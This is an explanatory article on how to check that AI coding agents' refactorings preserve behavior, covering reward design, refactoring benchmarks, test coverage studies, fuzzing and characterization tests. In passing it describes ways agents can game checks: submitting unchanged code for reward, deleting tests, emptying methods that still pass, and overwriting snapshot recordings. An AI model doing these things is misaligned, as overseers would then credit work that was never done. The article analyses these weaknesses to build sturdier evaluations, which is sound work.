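# Checking that AI coding agents' refactorings preserve behavior, beyond the existing tests

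## What it means for a refactoring to preserve behavior

Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, describes a refactoring as a change to internal structure that makes software "easier to understand and cheaper to modify without changing its observable behavior". A programmer might rename a confusing function, move it to another file, split a long function into shorter ones or merge duplicated code into a single copy. People who run the program afterwards should get the same results as before.

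Developers increasingly give refactoring work to coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them read and edit files and run commands. Companies train these agents on refactoring tasks, and researchers rank them on benchmarks. Both need a program that can determine, without a human reading the code, whether a refactoring preserved behavior.

Observable behavior is whatever a user or a calling program can detect: outputs, errors, exit codes, files written, responses sent. An early definition by William Opdyke, quoted in *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues, 2021), requires only that the same inputs give the same outputs before and after. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller definition for Java programs. The same calling code, run unchanged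 against both versions, must get the same return values, printed output, exceptions (errors that interrupt a program) and externally visible state. The new version must also still compile. This definition does not include running time, and engineers disagree about how much such a definition should cover.

Taken strictly, Fowler's definition excludes any edit that alters behavior. Researchers who check refactorings use "refactoring" more loosely, for a change meant to preserve behavior, so a refactoring can fail to preserve it. Gheyi and colleagues describe a case in which the built-in tool of IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used Java editor, moved part of a method into a new method. The original code read the first element of an array only when a certain condition held. The tool's version always read it, because it passed the element to the new method as an argument and Java evaluates arguments before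 a call begins. With an empty array and a false condition, the original program printed "ok" and the refactored one crashed. Even experienced IntelliJ developers did not understand the problem from the initial bug report.

### How a program scores an agent's attempt

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. The source of the expected answer is called the oracle. For most tests, the oracle is a person who typed the answer into the test. For a refactoring, the original code can also be the oracle, because the refactored code should give the same answer on any input, even where the original has a bug.

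*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single training attempt at fixing a bug or adding a feature. The agent receives a written description of the task and a copy of the repository (the project's files) inside a container, a software environment isolated from the rest of the computer. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and issues a command, such as listing a directory, opening a file, replacing a few lines or running a test. The container returns the output, and the model chooses its next command. The attempt ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on steps. A scoring program then collects the changed lines as a patch, applies it to the original repository and runs a set of tests. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.

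Reinforcement learning uses that number to adjust the model. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and training changes the model's parameters to make the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe for training software engineering agents. In the paper's default method, an attempt's credit is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at the task. Nobody reads the patches, so a patch that passes by luck earns the same credit as a correct one.

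The same kind of score can also select examples for a model to imitate. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering LLMs*, built 5,704 refactoring tasks and had a "teacher" model attempt each one. The teacher's work passed the checks on 4,889 tasks. A further filter removed garbled or malformed transcripts, leaving 4,572 attempts as training examples for a company's own coding model. If the checks in a setup like this accept a broken refactoring, the next model is trained to imitate it.

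### Why a refactoring task starts green

A bug-fix task starts with at least one failing test that reproduces the bug, and the agent must make it pass. Researchers call this a fail-to-pass test. The task usually also includes pass-to-pass tests, which pass before the agent changes the repository and must still pass afterward, to catch fixes that break something else.

A refactoring task starts from working code. This convention goes back to test-driven development, which Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* as red, green, refactor. The programmer writes a failing test, writes enough code to pass it, and then improves the structure while keeping the tests passing. Those who build refactoring tasks for agents often require the tests to pass at the start. Ebrahimi and colleagues accept a repository only if at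 least one test passes and none fails. This condition and their installation requirements left 306 of the 729 projects they examined. In *SmellBench* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent first plants poor structure in working code, the pipeline discards any case that still fails its tests after a round of repair. Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) set a looser condition in *CodeTaste*, requiring at least ten tests and a pass rate of 30 percent, both before and after the human developers' own refactoring.

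Every preservation check passes at the start, so an agent that submits the repository unchanged passes them all. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at one task. Two are correct refactorings, one breaks a test, and one changes nothing. With the existing tests as the only check, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Under the credit rule of Xu and colleagues, the attempt that changes nothing gets 1 minus 2/3, or +1/3, the same as each correct refactoring, while the attempt that broke a test gets −1. Doing nothing is also safer, since an edit can lose the reward but never raise it. Xu and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in ordinary issue-fixing. When the reward is the fraction of tests that pass, and most of them already passed, the penalty for breaking something can outweigh the gain from progress and discourage the agent from making changes.

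The remedy is a structure check, which tests whether the requested reorganization took place, regardless of whether behavior changed. If the reward requires both the structure check and the behavior check to pass, the idle attempt's reward drops to 0. Its credit becomes −2/3, and the credit of each correct refactoring rises to +2/3.

Structure checks take several forms. Ebrahimi and colleagues use conventional programming tools to make a reference version of each refactoring and derive the check from it. For a renamed function, the new name must appear in the file that defines it and the old name must be gone. They keep a structure test only if it fails on the original repository and passes on the reference version. Without this test, the task would have no test that fails before the refactoring. Thillen and colleagues write search patterns for code constructs that should disappear and for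 those that should appear. In Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), *SWE Atlas*, a language model grades the patch against a checklist written by engineers.

Passing a check on structure does not imply passing one on behavior, or the reverse. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite figures from another benchmark, SWE Refactor Bench, on 520 attempts to migrate code. In 30 attempts, the agent preserved the tested behavior but failed the audit of the migration; in 252, it passed the audit but failed the behavior tests. Raghavendra and colleagues found that, judged by tests alone, every model they compared would have passed 60 to 80 percent of their refactoring tasks. The pass rate on the mandatory checklist items was roughly 15 to 40 points lower. Their checklist also penalizes leftover definitions and poor maintainability, so the gap includes half-finished work as well as work not done.

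### The discount example

A small Python function can show how a preservation check goes wrong. The function looks up a discount code in a table and returns a default if the code has no entry.

```python
def discount(code, table, default):
    value = table.get(code)
    if value is None:
        return default
    return value
```

The call `table.get(code)` returns the stored value, or the special value `None` when the table has no entry for the code. An agent that receives the instruction to simplify this function might submit the following:

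```python
def discount(code, table, default):
    return table.get(code) or default
```

Suppose the repository has two tests. One looks up a listed code worth 10 and expects 10. The other looks up a missing code, with a default of 5, and expects 5. Both tests pass on the original and refactored versions, and together they execute every line of each. The refactored function would also pass a structure check requiring a one-line body, so the attempt would earn the full reward.

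But the two versions are different. Python's `or` returns its left side if that side counts as true, and its right side otherwise. Python's *Built-in Types* documentation lists zero of any numeric type among the values that count as false, so a listed code worth 0 gets the default instead.

| Call, with default 5 | Original | Refactored |
|---|---|---|
| Listed code worth 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Missing code | 5 | 5 |
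| Listed code worth 0 | 0 | 5 |

A shop that had set a promotion to zero would start giving customers 5 off. The zero-valued promotion code is a counterexample, an input on which the original and refactored versions behave differently. If a check passes the refactored version, that result is a false acceptance.

This mistake is easy to make because programmers use both forms to fill in defaults. *PEP 505* (Haase and Dower, 2015) proposes a new Python operator that would test only for `None`. Haase and Dower ran a script over the Python 3.7 standard library and found 449 `if` blocks and 27 one-line conditionals that supply a value in place of `None`, along with 120 uses of `or` that possibly do the same. They point out that `or` checks whether its left side counts as false, which is a broader condition than being `None`.

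Existing tests can miss a change like this in two ways. The first is that no test runs the affected code. If the discount example had no missing-code test, the line `return default` in the original would never run. An agent could then replace the whole body with `return table[code]`, which crashes when the code is missing, and the remaining test would still pass. Programmers look for this gap by measuring coverage, the share of code lines that the tests execute. The remaining test covers three of the four lines in the original body but 100 percent of either one-line rewrite, so it matters which version they measure. Gheyi and colleagues cite earlier research that found that many developers' test suites do not adequately exercise the methods and fields that a refactoring touches.

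Tests can also miss a change in behavior even when they run all of the code. The two discount tests fully cover both versions, but they miss the change because neither stores a zero. A test that stores a zero can still miss it if the default is also 0, because both versions then give the same result. It can also miss the change if it only asserts that the result is a number, because 0 and 5 both pass. A coverage report doesn't reveal these problems because it records only which lines ran, not the values they produced or whether a test checked those values.

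Exposing a behavior change takes little work once somebody knows an input that triggers it. Gheyi and colleagues collected 41 reported cases in which a Java refactoring tool had changed behavior, and for each they supplied a single test that passes on the original program and fails on the refactored version. The tests average 15 lines. The programs are tiny and the bugs were already known, so this average is weak evidence of how hard it is to find such an input in a large repository.

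### Preserved for which inputs, and by which observations

Whether the new `discount` preserves behavior depends on which inputs are allowed. If the shop's rules allow only positive numbers as stored values, the two versions agree on every input that can occur, so failing the agent's patch would be a false rejection. If the rules also allow zero, the patch is wrong.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, define equivalence relative to a set of inputs I. They count an original program C and a refactored program C′ as equivalent if C(i) = C′(i) for every i in I. They generated the inputs automatically, 2,000 for a single function and 1,000 for a whole program. The inputs had to stay within limits on types and on relations between arguments, which GPT-4 had proposed and people had checked by hand. About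 a fifth of the refactorings that changed behavior by this measure had passed the existing tests.

Checking the equality in that definition also requires choosing what to compare. Suppose the table stores 0.0 for a code and the default is 0. The original `discount` returns 0.0 and the refactored version returns 0. Python treats these as equal, so a check that compares return values finds no difference, but a check that compares printed receipts finds one because the first reads "0.0" and the second "0".

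A claim that a refactoring preserves behavior is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a set of inputs and a set of observations. Liang and colleagues call preservation "conditional on the observations made" and treat a passing test as evidence only about the tested behavior. One counterexample among the allowed inputs refutes the claim, but agreement on a finite sample does not establish that the versions agree on other inputs. For example, the two versions of `discount` would agree on two thousand calls with stored values between 1 and 100, but differ on a call with a stored value of 0 and a default of 5.

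## The existing test suite: the case for it and what it misses

The tests in a repository are also a finite sample of inputs and observations, but developers chose them, usually to check behavior that they or their users depend on. Many developers add a test when they fix a bug, so that the bug does not return. Each test records a developer's judgment that an input is allowed and its result matters, a judgment that doesn't come with an automatically generated input. For example, if a test looks up a missing discount code and expects the default, it records how the shop wants to treat unknown codes.

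The tests also take little time and effort to use. They already exist, and nobody has to write a specification first. A script can run them on any patch, and a second run on the same code normally gives the same result. Thillen and colleagues limit each run to 15 minutes, although their repositories average about 1,640 tests.

A test suite can also expose damage far from the edit. If an agent renames a function and overlooks one caller, a test of that caller can fail even though nobody wrote it to check the rename. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench ProMax* that agents doing large refactorings often edited the core files correctly but stopped before updating everything that depended on them, and the tests then failed.

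Structure checks can miss such damage. In one task from Thillen and colleagues, the agent had to reorganize Mockito, a Java testing library, into smaller packages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 99 percent of the structural rules, but it ran search-and-replace commands across the test files and left the project unable to build. Across all 100 tasks with detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 satisfied 89 percent of the rules on average and passed the tests on 76 tasks, while Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67 percent and passed on 43.

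Some researchers rely on existing tests alone. In *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026) asked gpt-4o-mini to refactor 100 small Python classes, ten times each. They counted any failing test as a change in behavior and concluded that the model generally preserved behavior. A new failure is a good reason to inspect a refactoring. How strong a pass is as evidence of preserved behavior depends on which code the tests run and which results they check.

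### How three benchmarks use tests

Three refactoring benchmarks from 2026 rely on test suites, and each adds something to them.

Xu, Yang and Chen (2026), in *SWE-Refactor*, collected 1,099 refactorings that developers had made in 18 Java projects. They searched the projects' commits with RefactoringMiner, which compares the syntax of two versions of a program and reports the refactorings between them. A second tool removed commits that mixed a refactoring with other changes. The researchers then compiled each project, ran its full test suite and dropped commits in which no test ran the refactored code.

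To count as a success, a model's code must compile and pass the tests once inserted into the project, and RefactoringMiner must detect the requested refactoring. Of 1,099 attempts by DeepSeek-V3, 554 compiled and passed the tests, but RefactoringMiner detected the requested refactoring in only 457 of those. The other 97, more than a sixth of the 554, would have counted as successes if only compilation and tests were required.

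Some attempts that passed the tests had removed code instead of reorganizing it. Xu, Yang and Chen had one copy of a model write the refactoring and another review it. The remaining failures included empty methods that compiled and passed every test, and only the structure check rejected them. The coverage filter could not rule this out because it requires only that some test run the developers' refactored code, not that any test fail when that code no longer works.

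A stronger agent, built on GPT-5.1-Codex, succeeded on 151 of 200 sampled tasks. It completed 138 of 167 single-step refactorings but only 13 of 33 compound ones, such as extracting a method and then moving it to another class. In most of its failures, it did only part of the requested refactoring or did a different one.

CodeTaste, the benchmark by Thillen and colleagues, has much larger tasks than SWE-Refactor. By their count, the developers' own refactorings changed an average of 91.5 files in CodeTaste and 1.1 in SWE-Refactor. An attempt that passes the tests is scored by the share of structural rules it satisfies, and one that fails them scores zero. An untouched repository also scores zero.

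CodeTaste can accept an agent's patch even when some tests fail. Because some tests give different results on the same code, it runs the suite five times on the original repository and five times on the developers' refactored version. It takes the lowest number of passing tests and the highest number of failing tests from these runs, and accepts a patch with at least that many passes and no more than that many failures.

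This rule compares the total numbers of passing and failing tests rather than individual test results. Suppose the original version passes 1,000 tests and fails 5, while the developers' version passes 990 and fails 8. An agent that breaks three working tests ends up with 997 passes and 8 failures, which is acceptable under the rule. Comparing totals is practical because large refactorings often rename, move or rewrite the tests themselves, which could make a test-by-test comparison difficult. For example, one CodeTaste task consists largely of changing how 178 test files in Amazon's command-line tool import a library.

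CodeTaste's entry requirement is low, at ten tests with 30 percent passing, though the average is about 1,640 tests. Unlike SWE-Refactor, CodeTaste does not require any test to run the code that the task changes, and neither number measures how many do.

Shi and colleagues put more work into the tests. They narrowed 29,782 candidate commits to 170 tasks in seven languages. Experts, assisted by language models, rewrote each task description and reviewed each test suite, removing tests that demanded a particular implementation or checked behavior outside the task. An agent succeeds at a task only if every remaining test passes. GPT-5.2 did best, succeeding on 41.2 percent of tasks.

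| Benchmark | Tasks | Average files changed by developers | Requirement for the tests | Structure check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Refactor | 1,099 | 1.1 | At least one runs the refactored code | RefactoringMiner |
| CodeTaste | 100 | 91.5 | At least ten, with 30% passing | Static rules |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | 170 | 11.5 | Expert review | No separate check |

### Tests from before and after the developers' refactoring

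SWE-Bench ProMax does not need a separate structure check because the suite that scores an agent includes tests that developers updated as part of their own refactoring, as well as tests that existed before the refactoring. The updated tests are there because Shi and colleagues select only commits that changed both test files and other files. The developers' changes to the tests average 185.5 lines across 4.5 files.

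Suppose the task is to rename `discount` to `apply_discount`. The existing tests call the old name, so they crash after a correct rename, and the developers have to edit them. The edited tests crash on the original code and pass on the renamed code, so they also check that the rename happened.

Updated tests are weaker evidence that a refactoring preserved behavior. Suppose a developer simplifies `discount` with `or`, and an existing test for a zero-valued code then fails because it gets 5 instead of 0. The developer might assume 5 is correct and change the test to expect it. An agent that preserved the original behavior would then fail the updated suite, and one that made the same change as the developer would pass. The experts who reviewed ProMax could catch such an edit, but only if they noticed that the expected answer had changed.

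Updated tests also contain the developers' choices of names and interfaces, so an agent that picks another sensible name fails unless the task description specifies the one in the tests. This is one reason Shi and colleagues rewrote the descriptions from scratch. Updated tests are available only for refactorings that somebody has already done. A company that gives an agent a new refactoring has only the existing tests and any it writes for the task.

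The agent can also edit the tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined Java pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. In those where agents changed tests without increasing coverage, excluding cases where coverage was already complete, the agents deleted 82 tests and added 31.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 accepted pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Among changes of similar size in the same repository, those with agent involvement deleted and modified existing tests less often than those without it. In many tasks, a scoring program can undo any changes to the tests by restoring the original test files before it runs them, but this doesn't work when the refactoring requires the tests to change.

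### How much changed code the tests run

In *An Empirical Investigation into the Impact of Refactoring on Regression Testing* (2012), Rachatasumrit and Kim measured how often existing tests reached refactored code in three Java projects: JMeter, XMLSecurity and Ant. They chose these projects partly for their many tests. They used one tool to identify refactorings between consecutive releases, removing its mistakes by hand, and another to trace which methods and fields each test used.

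The tests reached 160 of 738 refactored methods and fields, or 22 percent. They reached 28 percent of all methods and fields, so refactored code was somewhat less tested than the rest. The share varied so much between projects that a figure from one repository is a poor guide to another. Adding up the published counts by release gives 37 of 60 (62 percent) in XMLSecurity, 65 of 326 (20 percent) in Ant, and 58 of 352 (16 percent) in JMeter.

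Coverage also depended on the kind of refactoring. Tests reached fewer than 10 percent of the places where developers had replaced a method call with the method's body, or a bare number with a named constant. Rachatasumrit and Kim suggest that developers may not have added tests for these edits because they seem easy and rarely affect the interface that other code uses.

The same study found that 39 of 80 tests that newly failed after a release had run refactored code. Refactoring may not have caused all 39 failures. In one case, the fault occurred before the test reached the refactored method. The researchers also counted refactorings that developers had mixed with deliberate changes in behavior, so some failures may have come from those changes.

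More recently, Dipongkor and colleagues measured the diff coverage of changes made by five coding agents: Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. Diff coverage is the share of executable lines added by the agent that the tests run. They ran the full test suites for 213 accepted pull requests in Java and 1,664 in Python. Where an agent had also changed tests, they undid the test changes and ran the suite again to separate the contribution of the existing tests.

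Existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the added lines in Java and 27.0 percent in Python. The median Java pull request had 71.1 percent of its added lines covered, but in 64.8 percent of the Python pull requests the existing tests ran none of the added lines. If one of those Python pull requests had been a refactoring, a passing suite would have shown little more than that the rest of the program still worked.

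However, most of these pull requests were not refactorings. Many added features, and existing tests are unlikely to run code for a feature that did not exist when they were written. The researchers break the figures down by type of work only for pull requests that changed both code and tests. In Python, existing tests ran 18.3 percent of the added lines in new features, 36.4 percent in bug fixes and 42.9 percent in refactorings. The overall Python figure may therefore understate how much of a refactoring existing tests cover. Even so, existing tests did not run more than half of the added lines in those refactorings.

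The agents' own tests helped little. They raised the figure for Python refactorings from 42.9 to 46.6 percent, which was not statistically significant, and coverage improved in only 5 of the 44 pull requests. The Java data had no refactorings of this kind, so the study has no comparable figure.

Error handling had some of the lowest test coverage in both languages. Tests missed 86.0 percent of added lines in Java's `try` and `catch` blocks, which contain code that may fail and the response if it does, and 81.0 percent in the equivalent Python blocks. The Java figure is based on only 43 lines, but the Python figure is based on 1,356. Tests also missed 67.5 percent of the Java statements that raise an error and 82.3 percent of the Python ones. An agent that merges two error handlers, or replaces a specific error with a general one, may well be editing code that no test runs.

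Diff coverage can also make a refactoring look better tested than it is, because it counts added lines and ignores deleted ones. If the only test of `discount` looks up a listed code, the one-line rewrite has 100 percent diff coverage, although no test looks up an unlisted code.

Low coverage is not unique to agents' work. In the 95 repositories they could build, Milanese and colleagues measured how well tests covered changes to the program itself and detected no difference between pull requests with and without agent involvement. But a coding agent can produce many more refactorings than a developer has time to inspect, so test gaps that careful review once made up for may matter more.

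Some tests run code without checking any result, so they add to coverage but fail only if the code raises an error. Milanese and colleagues found no explicit check in 6.4 percent of the test methods added with agent involvement and 10.6 percent of those added without it. Some of these methods may call a helper that does the checking, so the true shares of tests that check nothing could be lower.

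### What tests miss in code they run

Dristi and Dwyer measured what tests miss even when they run the refactored program. They took problems from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, three collections of short Python programs that researchers use to test language models. Each problem comes with a reference solution and a set of tests. Dristi and Dwyer asked six models to refactor the reference solutions.

The researchers gave six models (CodeLlama, Codestral, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5, Olmo-3 and GPT-4o) two requests for each of 364 programs, one to simplify it and one to make it faster. The instructions allowed a model to return the program unchanged if it could not make the change safely. This produced 4,368 refactorings. The researchers removed 830 that failed to compile or ran out of time, which left 3,538.

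They then compared each refactoring with its original on the automatically generated inputs described earlier, a technique called fuzzing. For 933 of the 3,538 refactorings, or 26 percent, at least one input produced different outputs. The rate ranged from 19 percent for GPT-4o to 35 percent for Codestral. It was about the same whether the request was to make a program faster or to simplify it, although making a program faster often requires deeper changes.

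The tests that came with the problems caught 731 of those 933 refactorings. The other 202 passed every test, so the tests missed 21.65 percent of the behavior changes that fuzzing found.

| Collection | Tests per problem | Refactorings | Changed behavior | Of these, passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 (22.4%) |
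| Total | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 (21.65%) |

APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, yet its tests missed a slightly larger share of behavior changes. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the APPS tests may follow similar paths through the code. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because APPS programs are also more complex and have more places where behavior can differ undetected. Adding tests to the same programs might still have helped. But the number of tests, such as the average of 1,640 in CodeTaste, is weak evidence of how well a suite detects changes in behavior.

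The missed share of 21.65 percent is easy to misread. It is the share of broken refactorings that pass the tests. Somebody who accepts every refactoring that passes needs a different number, the share of passing refactorings that are broken. The published counts allow an estimate, if every refactoring that fuzzing found equivalent also passes the tests:

- Equivalent refactorings: 3,538 − 933 = 2,605
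- All passing refactorings: 2,605 + 202 = 2,807
- Broken share of those that pass: 202 / 2,807 = 7.2 percent

By the same calculation, the broken share is 5.6 percent for HumanEval, 6.8 percent for MBPP and 9.6 percent for APPS. APPS has the highest share mainly because the models broke more of its programs. The tests for all three collections missed a similar proportion of the broken programs.

The result depends on how often the model makes mistakes and how often the tests miss them. If b is the share of refactorings that are broken and m is the share of broken ones that the tests miss, then the broken share of passing refactorings is:

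bm / (bm + 1 − b)

If a model broke only 5 percent of programs and the tests still missed 21.65 percent of the broken refactorings, about 1.1 percent of accepted refactorings would be broken. If the error rate stayed at 26 percent but the tests missed half of the broken refactorings, about 15 percent of accepted refactorings would be broken. A better model can therefore make a weak test suite look adequate, although training against the tests could also increase the share of errors they miss.

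The estimate assumes that all equivalent refactorings pass the tests. If 5 percent of them failed, the broken share of all refactorings that passed would rise from 7.2 to about 7.5 percent. Fuzzing can also miss differences, so some of the 2,605 refactorings counted as equivalent may be broken. Any programs that the models returned unchanged also count as equivalent, and they lower the broken share even though they are not evidence of how well the models refactor.

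The share of broken refactorings that the tests missed depends on how the 830 excluded refactorings are counted. Ordinary tests would catch code that fails to compile, and probably many of the programs that ran out of time. If all 830 had counted as broken and caught, the tests would have missed 202 of 1,763 broken refactorings, or 11 percent instead of about 22. The 7.2 percent estimate would not change, because none of the excluded refactorings would have passed.

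The six models in this study are older than current coding agents, and each wrote its answer without running anything. An agent that can run the tests may find and repair the errors they reveal, but the tests won't help it find the rest. If agents had repaired all 731 refactorings that failed a test and left the other 202 broken ones alone, 5.7 percent of the 3,538 refactorings would still be broken while passing the tests.

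The programs are also much smaller than a typical repository, and they come with tests written to grade complete solutions. In a repository, many refactorings touch code that no test runs, so the missed share could be considerably higher. Dristi and Dwyer think their results may underestimate the problem in large codebases, since the models made more errors on the more complex APPS programs, but they say this needs further study. The 7.2 percent is best taken as an example of how the two rates combine, not as a forecast for a current agent in a real project.

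### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail after a refactoring that preserved behavior, usually because they depend on how the code works internally. Python programmers often test a function with a mock, a stand-in object that records the calls made to it. Suppose a test gives `discount` a mock table and requires exactly the call `table.get(code)`. An agent might change the call to `table.get(code, None)` to make the fallback explicit. Both calls return the same value for any ordinary Python dictionary, but the test fails because the recorded call is different.

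The best-known figures on this kind of error come from bug fixing. AI companies widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, to compare coding models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in the tests or the task description for 59.4 percent of the 138.

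In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and rejected many working solutions. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for functions that the task description never mentioned. A further 5.1 percent had other problems.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is an example of narrow tests. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name but the task description does not mention. A model could fix the bug completely and still fail because the import crashes before any test runs. A task from sympy, a mathematics library, is an example of wide tests. The developers fixed three problems at once, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

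These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and tasks with faulty tests are more likely to end up in such a group. The 59.4 percent corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. The true share of faulty tasks in the benchmark could be higher, because the review did not cover the other 362.

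Narrow tests can also favor models that saw the developers' solution in training. The same audit found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the real project had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. A model that solves the problem independently may fail because it doesn't use the expected name.

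For refactoring, this evidence applies most directly to tests that developers updated together with the code, as in SWE-Bench ProMax. The `get_annotation` test came with the fix and contained a name that the developers had just invented. Tests written before a refactoring cannot depend on names it introduces, but they can still reject correct work if they call an internal function that the refactoring removes, or inspect calls as the mock does. The audits do not measure how often this happens in refactoring tasks.

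Faulty tests can produce both kinds of error in the same benchmark. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of harder tasks, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after its own audit. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are also broken. Some have tests that are too strict, while others have tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. Human reviewers judged insufficient checking to be the main problem in 9.4 percent of tasks, while a review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1 percent.

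Removing a test that is too strict reduces false rejections, but it can leave code untested. The mock test for `discount` is too strict about how the function reads the table, yet it may be the only test that runs the function. If so, deleting it would let an agent break `discount` without any test failing. A safer repair is to give the function a real table and check the value it returns, but this takes more work, and somebody has to decide which values the table should contain.

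## Characterization tests: recording what the original code does

A characterization test checks that refactored code produces the same results as the original on a set of inputs. Before anyone edits the code, a programmer or a script runs it on those inputs and records the results. This is faster than writing more tests by hand, because nobody has to work out each expected answer.

The idea comes from work on legacy code. In *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, Michael Feathers (2002) argued that legacy code differs from other code mainly in lacking tests, and proposed building tests around such code before changing anything. For these tests, correct behavior is whatever the code "did yesterday". If a recorded result looks wrong, the programmer can deal with that separately.

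A second essay by Feathers, *Characterization Testing*, explains why these tests record what the code does. Once a system is in production, people rely on its behavior, so in a way it becomes "its own specification". Early in Feathers's career, users complained about a bug fix because they had depended on the behavior it removed. The essay also shows how to write a characterization test without knowing what the code will output. The programmer enters a dummy expected value, runs the test, and replaces the dummy value with the real output shown in the failure message.

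Golden master testing does the same for many inputs at once. In *Testing Legacy Code with Golden Master* (2012), a worked example from the software consultancy Codurance, a script generates 2,000 stock items for a badly written shop program, using a fixed random seed so that every run produces the same items. The script saves the program's output to a file, then reruns the program after each edit and compares the text. If the text differs, the programmer undoes the edit.

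Web developers use a version called snapshot testing, mostly to check what a page displays. Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues found snapshot tests in 340 of 13,256 popular JavaScript repositories (*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, 2026). In the 249 repositories whose tests they could run, adding snapshots to the other tests raised median coverage from 69.9 to 86.7 percent. The combined suites also detected 1.3 times as many planted faults as the other tests alone. One developer they surveyed explained that an ordinary test checks the output its writer expects to change, while a snapshot can reveal changes in other output.

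### Recording and replaying

The first step is to choose where to call the program. Feathers recommends a narrow interface that every effect of the edit must pass through. In a video rental program, for example, the classes that calculate prices might affect the rest of the system only through the `Customer` class. Tests of `Customer` would then detect any price change that affects the rest of the system. If somebody later adds an inventory report that reads prices directly, those tests are no longer enough.

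Next, a script runs the original program on each input and stores everything the check will compare. This includes errors as well as outputs, since the refactored version should normally raise the same errors on the same inputs.

Some results vary even when the code stays the same. *Golden Master Testing*, from the documentation for patterndb-yaml, a tool that cleans up program output, gives timestamps and transaction IDs as examples. A script can find many unstable results by running the original code several times, then discard them or replace the varying parts with a placeholder. But a refactoring that writes the wrong timestamp will then pass the tests.

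Another remedy is to control the source of the variation. *Approval Testing* (2024) recommends a fake clock that starts at a fixed time and advances by a fixed amount whenever the program reads it. This makes the output repeatable, but it can cause a correct refactoring to fail the test. If the original reads the clock twice and the new version reads it once, every later timestamp will be different.

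Finally, the script replays the same inputs on the refactored code and compares the results with the recordings. The recordings have to be stored where the agent can't access them. In Jest, the JavaScript testing tool that Fujita and colleagues studied, a snapshot test with no stored snapshot saves the current output instead of checking it. So if an agent deleted the snapshot files, the next run would save the refactored code's output as the expected result.

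### Where the inputs come from

Two widely used Java tools generate inputs automatically. Randoop builds sequences of method calls, runs them and uses the results to discard illegal or redundant sequences (*TestMap*, 2026). EvoSuite uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines tests and keeps those that score better on a goal such as coverage. Both tools then add checks that record what the code did.

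In an undergraduate thesis, *Analisando suítes de teste manuais e automáticas para identificar faltas de refatoramento* (2021), Cordeiro measured how much such tests add to a developer-written suite. The experiment used seven Java projects and one kind of refactoring, moving part of a method into a new method. Cordeiro introduced 197 faults one at a time, such as passing the wrong argument to the new method or ignoring the value it returned, and ran each suite against them.

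| Suite | Tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests | 4,705 | 122 (61.9%) |
| Randoop | 15,280 | 92 (46.7%) |
| EvoSuite | 11,985 | 110 (55.8%) |
| Randoop and EvoSuite | 27,265 | 136 (69.0%) |
| All three | 31,970 | 172 (87.3%) |

The generated tests caught 50 of the 75 faults that the developers' tests missed. No suite caught the other 25, though some of those edits may not have changed behavior. The developers' tests caught 36 faults that the generated tests missed, so neither could replace the other.

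Randoop generated more than three times as many tests as the developers wrote, but its tests caught fewer faults. Cordeiro found that they called only public methods and mostly checked whether a result was null or empty, or whether the code raised an error. A test like that can run the faulty code without recording the value that changed. Both tools also had trouble building objects that contain other objects.

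*Avaliando Suites Automaticamente Geradas para Validação de Refatoramentos* (Silva, 2018) describes a faulty refactoring in an accounting program. The original method looked up an account only if its ID was not zero. The refactoring moved this condition into a new method but reversed it, so the program looked up an account only if the ID was zero. To expose the fault, a test needs a database session that contains a matching account, because with an empty session both versions would probably find nothing and return the same result.

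In *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023), Da Silva, Borba and colleagues looked for cases in which two developers' edits interfered with each other after a merge. They tried to help the test generators by saving objects that existing tests had created and supplying them as inputs. Their best setup found 9 of 28 such conflicts, with few false alarms. It did not use the saved objects, but ran EvoSuite on code that had been changed slightly to make it easier to test. Detecting these conflicts, like detecting refactoring faults, requires an input that exposes an unintended change in behavior.

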